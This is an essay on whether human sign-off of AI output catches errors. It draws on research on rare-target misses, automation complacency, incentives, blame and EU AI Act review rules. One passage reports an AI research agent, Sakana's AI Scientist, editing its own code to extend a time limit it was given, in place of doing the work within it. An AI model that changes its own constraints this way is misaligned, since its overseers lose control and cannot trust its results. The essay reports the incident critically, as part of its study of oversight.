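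Raising the bar for rejecting an output can be sensible when errors are rare. Among 1,000 outputs of which ten are wrong, the lower bar lets through about 1.6 errors and rejects about 157 correct outputs. The higher bar lets through five errors and rejects about 23 correct outputs. The higher bar is better unless a missed error does at least 39 times as much harm as a false rejection. People who search for rare things seem to raise the bar without deciding to, even in work where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

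Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital, spread over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Six of the radiologists then read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

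The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory and clinic differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. The clinic may also have been busier or more distracting. But the result closely matches the laboratory findings, and a better-controlled test would be almost impossible to run on real patients.

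Having several people vote does not necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. Voting magnifies whichever answer individuals give more often. If three people work independently and each has a 60% chance of missing an error, a majority will miss it 65% of the time, but all three will miss it only 22% of the time. An organisation would therefore do better to let any one approver stop an output, though that rule would multiply false rejections, and people who all expect to find nothing are unlikely to be fully independent.

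Researchers still disagree about why searchers miss rare targets. One explanation is that searchers apply a stricter criterion for reporting a target. A study of 60 people by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gives another in its title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. An employer would need different remedies for approvers who stop paying attention and for those who look properly but hesitate to object.

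### Does the effect apply to AI output?

The closest evidence from before generative AI comes from people supervising other automated systems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though they still noticed fewer than people monitoring by hand. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring of a simulated aircraft display. With highly reliable systems, their monitoring got worse as they gained experience.

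A heavier workload makes this worse. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people watch several automated displays that were right between 70% and 95% of the time. Participants noticed fewer failures when they were busier. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

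One experiment suggests that approvers who do nothing but check may catch errors more reliably than those who approve outputs in the middle of other work, at least over sessions of half an hour. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system checked for faults. After about 20 minutes, people noticed far fewer of the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had alternated between low and high. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability.

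Evidence about generative AI is thinner. Dangerous commands were rare for Anthropic's testers, who caught a far smaller share of them than people did in Hossain and colleagues' study, where half the requests were unsafe. Rarity may explain part of that gap, but so may differences in the tasks, the people and the information they had. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors people saw, but it measured their willingness to use the tool afterward, not whether they caught its mistakes.

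People miss some AI errors for reasons unrelated to how rare the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though the share of defects they found varied widely. More frequent errors would not have helped them much, because they didn't know which test to run.

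The rare-target effect is well established for people searching images, including professionals, and likely for people reviewing AI-written text or code. Its size for those reviewers is unknown, and measuring it would take an experiment that gave similar reviewers the same AI outputs and changed only how many were wrong. The effect could be smaller than in laboratory studies of visual search, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and approvers seldom get such feedback. Small studies in the analysis also reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. But the students sorting blood cells missed half of the rare cancers even without feedback during the main task. The researchers had told them how rare the cancers would be, much as a software company might tell its customers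 that its system is 99% accurate.

### The price of vigilance

An approver may also rationally decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, showed with an economic model that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, an employer might respond by delaying use of the better AI, letting it run unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

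A simple condition, which is an illustration and not Bastani and Cachon's model, shows why the price rises. Let *c* be what a careful check costs the approver in effort, *e* the base error rate, and the gain the amount by which care raises the catch rate. Care prevents a missed error in a share *e* × gain of the outputs. It therefore pays the approver only if

approver's loss from a missed error > *c* / (*e* × gain in catch rate)

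Suppose a careful check takes effort the approver values at $2 and raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. When 5% of outputs are wrong, care is worthwhile for the approver only if they would lose more than $80 from each missed error. When 0.5% are wrong, the threshold is $800. These amounts are the approver's own losses, in money, reputation or conscience, not the organisation's. If the organisation traces only one missed error in ten back to the person who approved it, the thresholds rise to $800 and $8,000 per traced error.

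*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends Bastani and Cachon's result to a wide range of payment schemes. In its model, a worker can submit the AI's answer unchanged or try to find its mistakes, and the employer sees only whether the submitted answers are right. With the figures above, when the AI errs in 5% of cases, workers who check are right 97.5% of the time and those who don't are right 95% of the time. When it errs in 0.5% of cases, the rates are 99.75% and 99.5%, so an employer who pays for accuracy is paying for a difference of a quarter of a percentage point.

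Yin and colleagues proved that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, and workers care only about their average earnings, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. Other schemes, such as a large bonus for a near-perfect record, might slow this growth, but under any scheme that rewards only accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Random spot checks don't avoid this problem, because most of the outputs they sample are correct too.

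Their solution is to plant errors in a known share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for correcting them. The reward for care then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. In the illustration, planting errors in 2% of outputs when 0.5% are already wrong would cut the approver's threshold from $800 to about $160, if missing a planted error costs the approver as much as missing a real one.

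These results are about rational workers who dislike effort, but many professionals check carefully for reasons other than a bonus. The radiologists in the mammogram study had strong professional reasons to find every cancer, yet they missed some. This suggests that attention can fail even when incentives are sound, so paying approvers more would not necessarily solve both problems.

It can also be right to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who counts the full cost of every missed error as their own. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that slips through costs 600 minutes later. Such a worker should not check at all once fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. Above that rate, the best amount of checking shrinks as the AI improves:

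| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best checking time | Catch rate | Share of outputs with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 11.5 minutes | 90% | 0.85% |
| 4.25% | 8 minutes | 80% | 0.85% |
| 0.85% | 0 | 0% | 0.85% |

If the AI becomes ten times as accurate, the finished work still contains just as many errors, because the worker uses the whole improvement to save time on checking. Quality improves only once the AI's accuracy passes the point at which the worker stops checking. The number of errors staying exactly the same depends on Lijo's assumption about how people find errors, but more generally, a falling catch rate doesn't always mean that somebody is neglecting their duty.

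Reviewers may stop checking too early if they underestimate the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, the model usually checked nothing and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. When told the true rate, it let none through. Human reviewers might respond differently, but they also have to rely on an estimate of the error rate, and an outdated or overly optimistic one would give them a reason to stop checking.

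### Better AI and more errors

The number of errors that get through can rise as the AI improves, even if reviewers catch the same share of them. That number equals volume × *e* × (1 − *d*), where *e* is the error rate and *d* is the catch rate. If volume triples and the error rate halves, missed errors increase by 50% (3 × ½ = 1.5). Naito uses this formula to argue that institutions can lose control of errors when volume outpaces review.

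| | Outputs per day | Base error rate | Catch rate | Errors that get through | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 5% | 60% | 8 | 2.0% |
| Better AI, same care | 1,200 | 2.5% | 60% | 12 | 1.0% |
| Better AI, less care | 1,200 | 2.5% | 30% | 21 | 1.75% |

One reply is that each output is now safer, since a document in the middle row is half as likely to be faulty as before. This is a strong argument when the AI replaces work that people used to do. Suppose employees used to write the extra 800 documents and left errors in 2% of them. The organisation's total would then have fallen from 24 errors a day to 12.

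The reply is weaker when the extra outputs are work that nobody would otherwise have done. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If many of those inventions weren't worth patenting, a lower error rate per application does little for the companies that have to deal with more invalid patents. Naito goes further and holds that only the total number of errors matters where they can do severe harm. That seems too strong, since the extra outputs may also prevent harm, as extra cancer scans would. The reply also assumes that the approver keeps checking. If the catch rate in the example fell below 20%, each output would be riskier than before, despite the better AI.

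Naito expresses the limit on review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total available time. If the load (*V* × *L*) grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point where it exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years. Slowing the load's growth delays that point much longer. The model is theoretical, and Naito hasn't fitted it to data from any institution.

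It also applies mainly to places where outsiders can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A company whose staff approve its own AI's output chooses how much the AI produces. If approvers have 24 seconds for each document, the company can generate fewer documents, hire more approvers or stop claiming that somebody checks them all.

### A legal limit on slides

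American law already limits how many slides a cytotechnologist may examine in a day. Cytotechnologists examine cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors, which few samples contain. In 1987, Walt Bogdanich reported in the Wall Street Journal that laboratories were missing cancers because overworked staff, some of them paid by the slide, read samples too fast. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The resulting regulations let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and require at least eight hours for that many. At that limit, each slide gets an average of at least 4.8 minutes, four times as long as an approver has for each of 400 outputs in an eight-hour day.

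The rules treat 100 slides as a maximum and forbid laboratories to use it as a target. The maximum applies to a screener's combined work at all laboratories, so a screener can't read 100 slides at one job and then start again at a second. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on the accuracy of that person's work, and reconsider it at least every six months. Laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical samples that a screener has called negative.

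It's hard to say how many cancers have been caught because of the cap, since it arrived together with the re-examinations and other new quality controls. Evidence about the right limit came later, after laboratories had adopted computers that point screeners to the most suspicious parts of a slide, which let them get through many more slides. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology concluded that the federal limits for this computer-assisted work were so high that screeners might miss more abnormalities. It recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day and spend no more than seven hours a day screening.

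An employer couldn't simply apply the slide limit of 100 or 70 to AI outputs, because slides are fairly uniform, whereas an AI system may produce a two-line email and then a 50-page contract. A limit based on minutes of review would fit such varied work better than one based on the number of items. Someone would also need to measure how accurate each approver is at a given pace, as the slide rules require for each screener.

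## Who is blamed when approved AI work is wrong?

When an approver has too little time to check, some errors get through under that person's name. The organisation then knows whom to ask about a mistake, even if someone else chose the AI system, set the pace of work and decided what information the approver would see. Critics of human oversight think this makes the approver a convenient person to blame. Some economists think people check because they could be blamed.

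### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, which continues to look faultless.

One of Elish's two main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without those readings, so the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots control and removed automatic stall protection. One pilot raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after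 the sensors froze.

The pilots made a fatal mistake, but the aircraft's design made it harder to correct. The controls gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose enough to help, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still led with the pilots, and the one Elish quotes didn't mention the sensor problem until its second half.

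Formal rules also tend to place the blame on the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft that software flies most of the time. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's.

French courts have since reached different conclusions about the crash. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023 because it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the accident. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. That ruling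 cleared the pilots 17 years after the crash. Prosecutors had blamed poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) notes that the official crash investigation had focused mainly on the crew, and both companies said they would appeal again.

Elish expects moral crumple zones, where operators take the blame, to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the machine and its manufacturer rather than its operators. The public learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the software.

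Elish's closest example to an approver is the safety driver in a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The driver, who according to police had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver may well have deserved some blame, but that doesn't explain why prosecutors never charged Uber.

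A handful of cases chosen to illustrate a pattern can't show how common it is. Elish's argument is also mainly about press coverage and public opinion, which may differ from what a court or an employer decides.

### When a required check protects the system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) extended the criticism from accidents to laws. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and official documents on such oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

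Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also argues that requiring a human check makes flawed systems easier to adopt, because officials can answer any worry about errors by pointing to the human. Vendors and agencies can then promote an algorithm as better than people while assuring critics that people will correct it. Austria's public employment service, for instance, praised its job-seeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people objected.

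In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said that face recognition had not failed, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had given them a tool with that error rate.

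Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that worried the court.

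Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too broad. People removed most of the serious errors from dictated medical notes, and the best-informed approvers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped three quarters of unsafe actions. Green's argument about legitimacy still holds, because a law that requires a human reviewer, but no check that the reviewer can catch the errors, will allow bad systems along with good ones. However, Green's evidence for this argument shows only that officials cite human oversight when they defend an algorithm, not that they would have abandoned the algorithm if they couldn't cite it.

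### What mock jurors decide

Experiments with mock jurors test how ordinary people assign blame when a professional and an AI system have both looked at a case. Radiology is a natural setting because, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes, legal doctrine traditionally holds clinicians liable for medical errors.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. Each participant read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over missed lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

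| What participants read | Held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed | Held the radiologist liable for the missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Verdicts were much harsher on radiologists who had overruled an AI that was right. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, verdicts did not differ significantly from those in the version without AI, so the AI's error did not clearly reduce the radiologist's blame.

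Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed case. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants found the radiologist liable, but that share fell to 48.8% when participants were also told how often such flags were false alarms. Without that information, they may have assumed that a flag is nearly always right.

An AI's flag can also make an error look more obvious afterwards than it was at the time. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and jurors can see it themselves. The flag adds a record that the AI pointed out the abnormality before the harm was done.

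A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept every flag, including false alarms. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found a related pattern among 2,000 US adults who judged a doctor whose treatment decision had caused harm. They considered the doctor less liable for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But rejecting advice to depart from standard care did not similarly reduce the doctor's perceived liability.

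Blame also depends on whether the radiologist looks at the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by the same group, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. With two groups of about equal size, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is roughly 11 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

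The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were giving credit for the second look. That is reasonable if a second look catches more errors, but a hospital could adopt it purely as legal protection and spend its radiologists' time on reviews that change nothing.

These experiments don't directly test the moral crumple zone. Participants judged only the radiologist, so they couldn't shift blame to or from the AI's developer. The radiologists were also free to disagree with the AI, so participants who blamed them for using that freedom badly weren't blaming a powerless operator. Participants also read only a short description, whereas real jurors would hear experts from both sides and argue among themselves.

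### Lawyers and consultants who signed

Even before AI existed, American federal judges could punish lawyers for signing a court filing without reasonable inquiry into its contents. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit against an airline. The resulting brief cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented, complete with quotations (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*). A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking the citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and especially criticized them for standing by the cases after the airline's lawyers had failed to find them.

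Many more lawyers have since done the same. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases worldwide that involve AI-invented material, and it had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves, so not all of these cases are failures of professional sign-off. But in 2026 even Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, turned out to have filed AI-generated citations to cases that don't exist. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, calls this conclusive evidence that no review process built on human attention can work.

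The Sullivan & Cromwell filing shows only that a duty to check, even one backed by sanctions and a valuable reputation, doesn't guarantee that anybody checks properly. It can't show that the duty has no effect, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed before filing. Suppose AI tools put false citations into 5,000 draft filings, and lawyers who feared sanctions caught nine in ten. The courts would see 500 bad filings, the same number as if the tools had put false citations into only 500 drafts and the lawyers had caught none. The number of bad filings can also rise because more lawyers use AI, even if each of them checks more carefully than before.

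A better test would need a comparison group. Some American judges have required lawyers to certify separately that they have checked any AI-generated text, while others have relied on the ordinary signature. Researchers could compare how the frequency of false citations changed in the two sets of courtrooms, much as they did for the naming of audit partners. They would have to account for the fact that judges who introduce such a rule may also look harder for violations.

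In a well-known case outside the courts, the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the government in 2025 under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report covered the system that automatically penalises job seekers who miss their welfare obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

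In both New York and Australia, someone outside the organisation found the errors. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases in a brief, so a lawyer who signs without checking has a fair chance of being caught. Nobody has the job of checking the footnotes in a consultant's report, so Deloitte's errors might easily have gone unnoticed.

### The case for making the user pay

Sign-off may work by shifting blame to the approver, although critics say this blames the wrong person. An approver who will lose nothing when approved work fails has little selfish reason to read it carefully. If the developer, the employer, the author and the approver all share responsibility, each can blame the others, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called "the problem of many hands". Nobody fully controls a complex system, so a rule that excused everyone without full control would excuse almost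 everyone. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, because society can't hold a machine to account in the same way. People who know they'll answer for the result may also refuse to use AI for unsuitable work, or demand more time before approving AI output.

De Chiara and colleagues built an economic model of part of this argument. A user must decide whether to go ahead with something risky, such as building a bridge from an AI-generated design. Going ahead brings the user a benefit *V*. With probability *q*, the project is dangerous, in which case going ahead also does harm *H* to other people and damage *R* to the user's reputation.

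The AI recommends for or against the project. Its recommendation is right if it is reliable in that case, and no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating. The user can check the AI's work at a cost *k*, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. An exposed hallucination shows that the recommendation is worthless, but not whether the project is dangerous. When the danger is high enough, the sensible response is to drop the project.

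De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *R* = 4, *q* = 30%, *m* = 80% and *k* = 0.2. Suppose that the AI is reliable half the time. Out of 1,000 projects, 300 are dangerous, and the AI recommends going ahead with 600, of which 75 are dangerous. The model then gives these results, leaving out the price of the AI:

| Per 1,000 projects | User goes ahead without checking | User checks first |
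|---|---|---|
| Projects that go ahead | 600 | 400 |
| Dangerous projects among them | 75 | 15 |
| Safe projects dropped because of the check | 0 | 140 |
| User's net gain if the user pays for harm | 600 | 1,120 |
| User's net gain if the developer pays for harm | 2,100 | 1,420 |

If users have to pay for the harm, they do better by checking, even though the check also stops 140 safe projects. Because they pay for everything that other people lose, the choice that is best for them is also best for society. If the developer pays instead, users do better by skipping the check, and five times as many dangerous projects go ahead.

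Liability doesn't make users check whatever the circumstances. In these high-risk cases, checking can pay for a liable user only if

*m*/*k* ≥ *q*(*H* + *R*) / (*V* × [*q*(*H* + *R*) − *V*])

With the figures above, the check has to expose at least about 11% of hallucinations. Even if it exposes 80%, a liable user will check only when the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range, the user ignores the AI's recommendation and takes the safe option, and above it, the user follows the recommendation unchecked. Both choices are efficient in the model.

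If users can't see how accurate an AI system is before they buy it, and the developer never pays for harm, the developer has no financial reason in the model to make the system more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour making users liable only where this leads to checking that is worth the cost. Once the AI is reliable enough, they find that the developer should pay, because users would do little checking under either rule, but a liable developer would keep improving the system. If accuracy were public, making users liable would give both sides the right incentives.

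The law could instead excuse users who prove that they checked. But a court may be able to verify that a user checked and not what the user found. In that case, under the model, some users with little reputation at stake will check only to escape liability, and will go ahead even after finding a hallucination. An approval log that records who opened a document, but not what they concluded, would encourage this behaviour, and jurors who give credit for a second look without asking what it achieved might do the same.

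### Approvers who can refuse and approvers who can't

The user in this model chooses whether to use AI, keeps the benefit of going ahead, can drop the project and has enough money to pay for the harm. That describes an engineering firm or a hospital much better than a junior employee, and it seldom fits the person who clicks "approve". An employee who loses a job over a bad approval has suffered badly, but that loss may be tiny compared with the harm, and the employer has kept the profit from the approvals that went well.

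Suppose an employee has to approve the 600 recommended projects, has no time for a check that could expose a hallucination, and can't refuse without a specific reason. All 75 dangerous projects will go ahead whether or not the employee is liable, so the threat of blame changes who suffers afterwards but prevents no harm. If the employer is liable, it can hire more approvers, slow the work down or stop using the AI. The economic argument for blame is therefore much stronger for holding the employer liable than for punishing whoever signed.

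Blaming the individual makes more sense if that person had a real opportunity to stop the error. A senior engineer who had an hour, the test results and the authority to block a release, but approved it unread, skipped a check they could have done. Many approvers have some power to stop an error, but less than that engineer. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches had the professional standing to object, but the company should bear more of the blame because it designed the process and decided how many doctors to employ.

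AI agents extend this problem to people who may not think of themselves as approvers. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, quotes OpenAI's 2025 assurance to ChatGPT agent users that "you're always in control". The report argues that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise an agent. Users then risk becoming moral crumple zones, a term Elish developed at the same institute.

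Part of the difficulty is that people who give an agent a goal also let it decide how to reach it. Passi and Singh recall a 2024 test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who reviewed only the final results could have approved them without knowing that the system had ignored an instruction.

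Passi and Singh conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that users can intervene effectively only if they understand what an AI agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing and can change its behaviour in time. They want developers to make an agent's steps easier to inspect, and organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

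Their fieldwork helps explain why supervising an agent is hard, but it covered only one laboratory, so it can't establish how often users take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. Some users have more power than the report's general argument suggests. Someone who turns off the confirmation step and lets an agent spend money from a personal account has made a choice and can fairly bear some of the cost. Sharing responsibility between developers and organisations, as Passi and Singh recommend, could bring back the problem of many hands unless each has a duty specific enough that people can tell who broke it.

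### Redress and learning

Having someone answerable for a decision can be worthwhile even if it catches no errors. People harmed by a decision want an explanation and often compensation, and need somebody who is obliged to provide them. Each company in the Air France case was fined €225,000, which Insurance Journal equates to a few minutes of revenue. Daniele Lamy, who leads the victims' association and lost a son in the crash, still said that justice had been done and that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". Few individual approvers could pay for a crash or a wrongly denied treatment, so compensation usually has to come from their employer or its insurer.

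An organisation can also use a named approver to learn from a mistake, by asking what that person saw, how long they had and why the work looked right. But it will learn little if it stops asking questions once it has somebody to blame. Elish's other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which headlines attributed to human error. Operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident. A presidential commission put much of the emphasis on the operators, but one of its central recommendations was to design control systems around the people who use them.

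Punishment can make learning harder if people expect it for any mistake. When their opponents couldn't find the cases, the New York lawyers defended the citations instead of admitting the error. An engineer who expects to lose their job over one bad approval has a similar reason to hide what happened. Passi and Singh recommend independent incident reviews with access to the relevant records, which would rely less on the account of someone afraid of punishment.

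Different parties can be responsible for explaining an error and for paying for it. An organisation could compensate the victims itself, require its approvers to explain what they did, and discipline an approver only for skipping a check that they had the time, information and authority to make.

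## What do laws and professions accept as a real approval?

Punishing an approver for skipping a check is fair only if there is some way to tell a real approval from a nominal one. The same distinction matters in law because, under several laws, an organisation that can show that a person reviewed the AI's work escapes a duty it would otherwise have. That gives it a reason to review the work, but also to claim a review that never took place.

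### Publishing without an AI label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a news summary of a town council's decision. They can leave the label off if the text has had human review or editorial control and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

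The first condition is about assurance and the second is about answerability. A publisher must meet both, so it can't avoid the label just by putting somebody's name on an article nobody has read.

The Act doesn't explain what a review involves. In guidelines on this provision, the European Commission (2026) describes it as "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone who knows the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, having an editorial policy and "cursory editorial approval" don't count. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person then corrects only the grammar, the article still needs a label.

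An approval also covers only the version the reviewer saw. If AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies. A publisher could easily lose the exception by accident, for example if its website software uses AI to rewrite an article for phone screens after an editor has checked it.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the guidelines ask publishers to disclose who holds it. The holder can be the publishing company itself, so the public may never learn who checked the facts.

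The exception is useful to a publisher that expects readers to distrust labelled text, because the sign-off lets it drop the label even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Whether the exception also improves the text depends on how easily the authorities can detect a sham review, and the rules on this are weak. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must have a review policy, identify who is responsible and describe the staff and procedures they use, though media companies can rely on their existing editorial standards. But signatories don't have to document individual reviews.

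An inspector can find out who is responsible for an unlabelled article, but may find no evidence of whether anyone checked it. An error in the article is only weak evidence that nobody did, because careful reviewers miss errors too. A reference to a publication that doesn't exist would be stronger evidence, because looking up a reference is one of the simplest fact-checks.

There are reasons for requiring so little. Keeping a record of every review would burden small publishers, and inspectors who could demand such records from newspapers would see much of their editorial work. The code specifically protects editorial independence and journalists' sources.

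### Oversight of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate oversight rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

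The article names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. The supplier must enable the people overseeing the system "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much. But people who are aware of this tendency can still be misled. Flawed ChatGPT advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training in AI.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for automation bias between the supplier and the organisation using the system. The supplier has the duty concerning awareness of the bias and can add a warning to the screen, but the organisation decides how many cases each person must clear in a day.

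The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers themselves to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article mentions time. An employer might argue that a well-trained employee with 24 seconds for each decision meets the requirement. A regulator could reply that the necessary support includes enough time, but no court has decided the point.

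The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so either can stop it. EU or national law can drop this requirement for policing, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. A false match in these fields can do great harm, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit showed.

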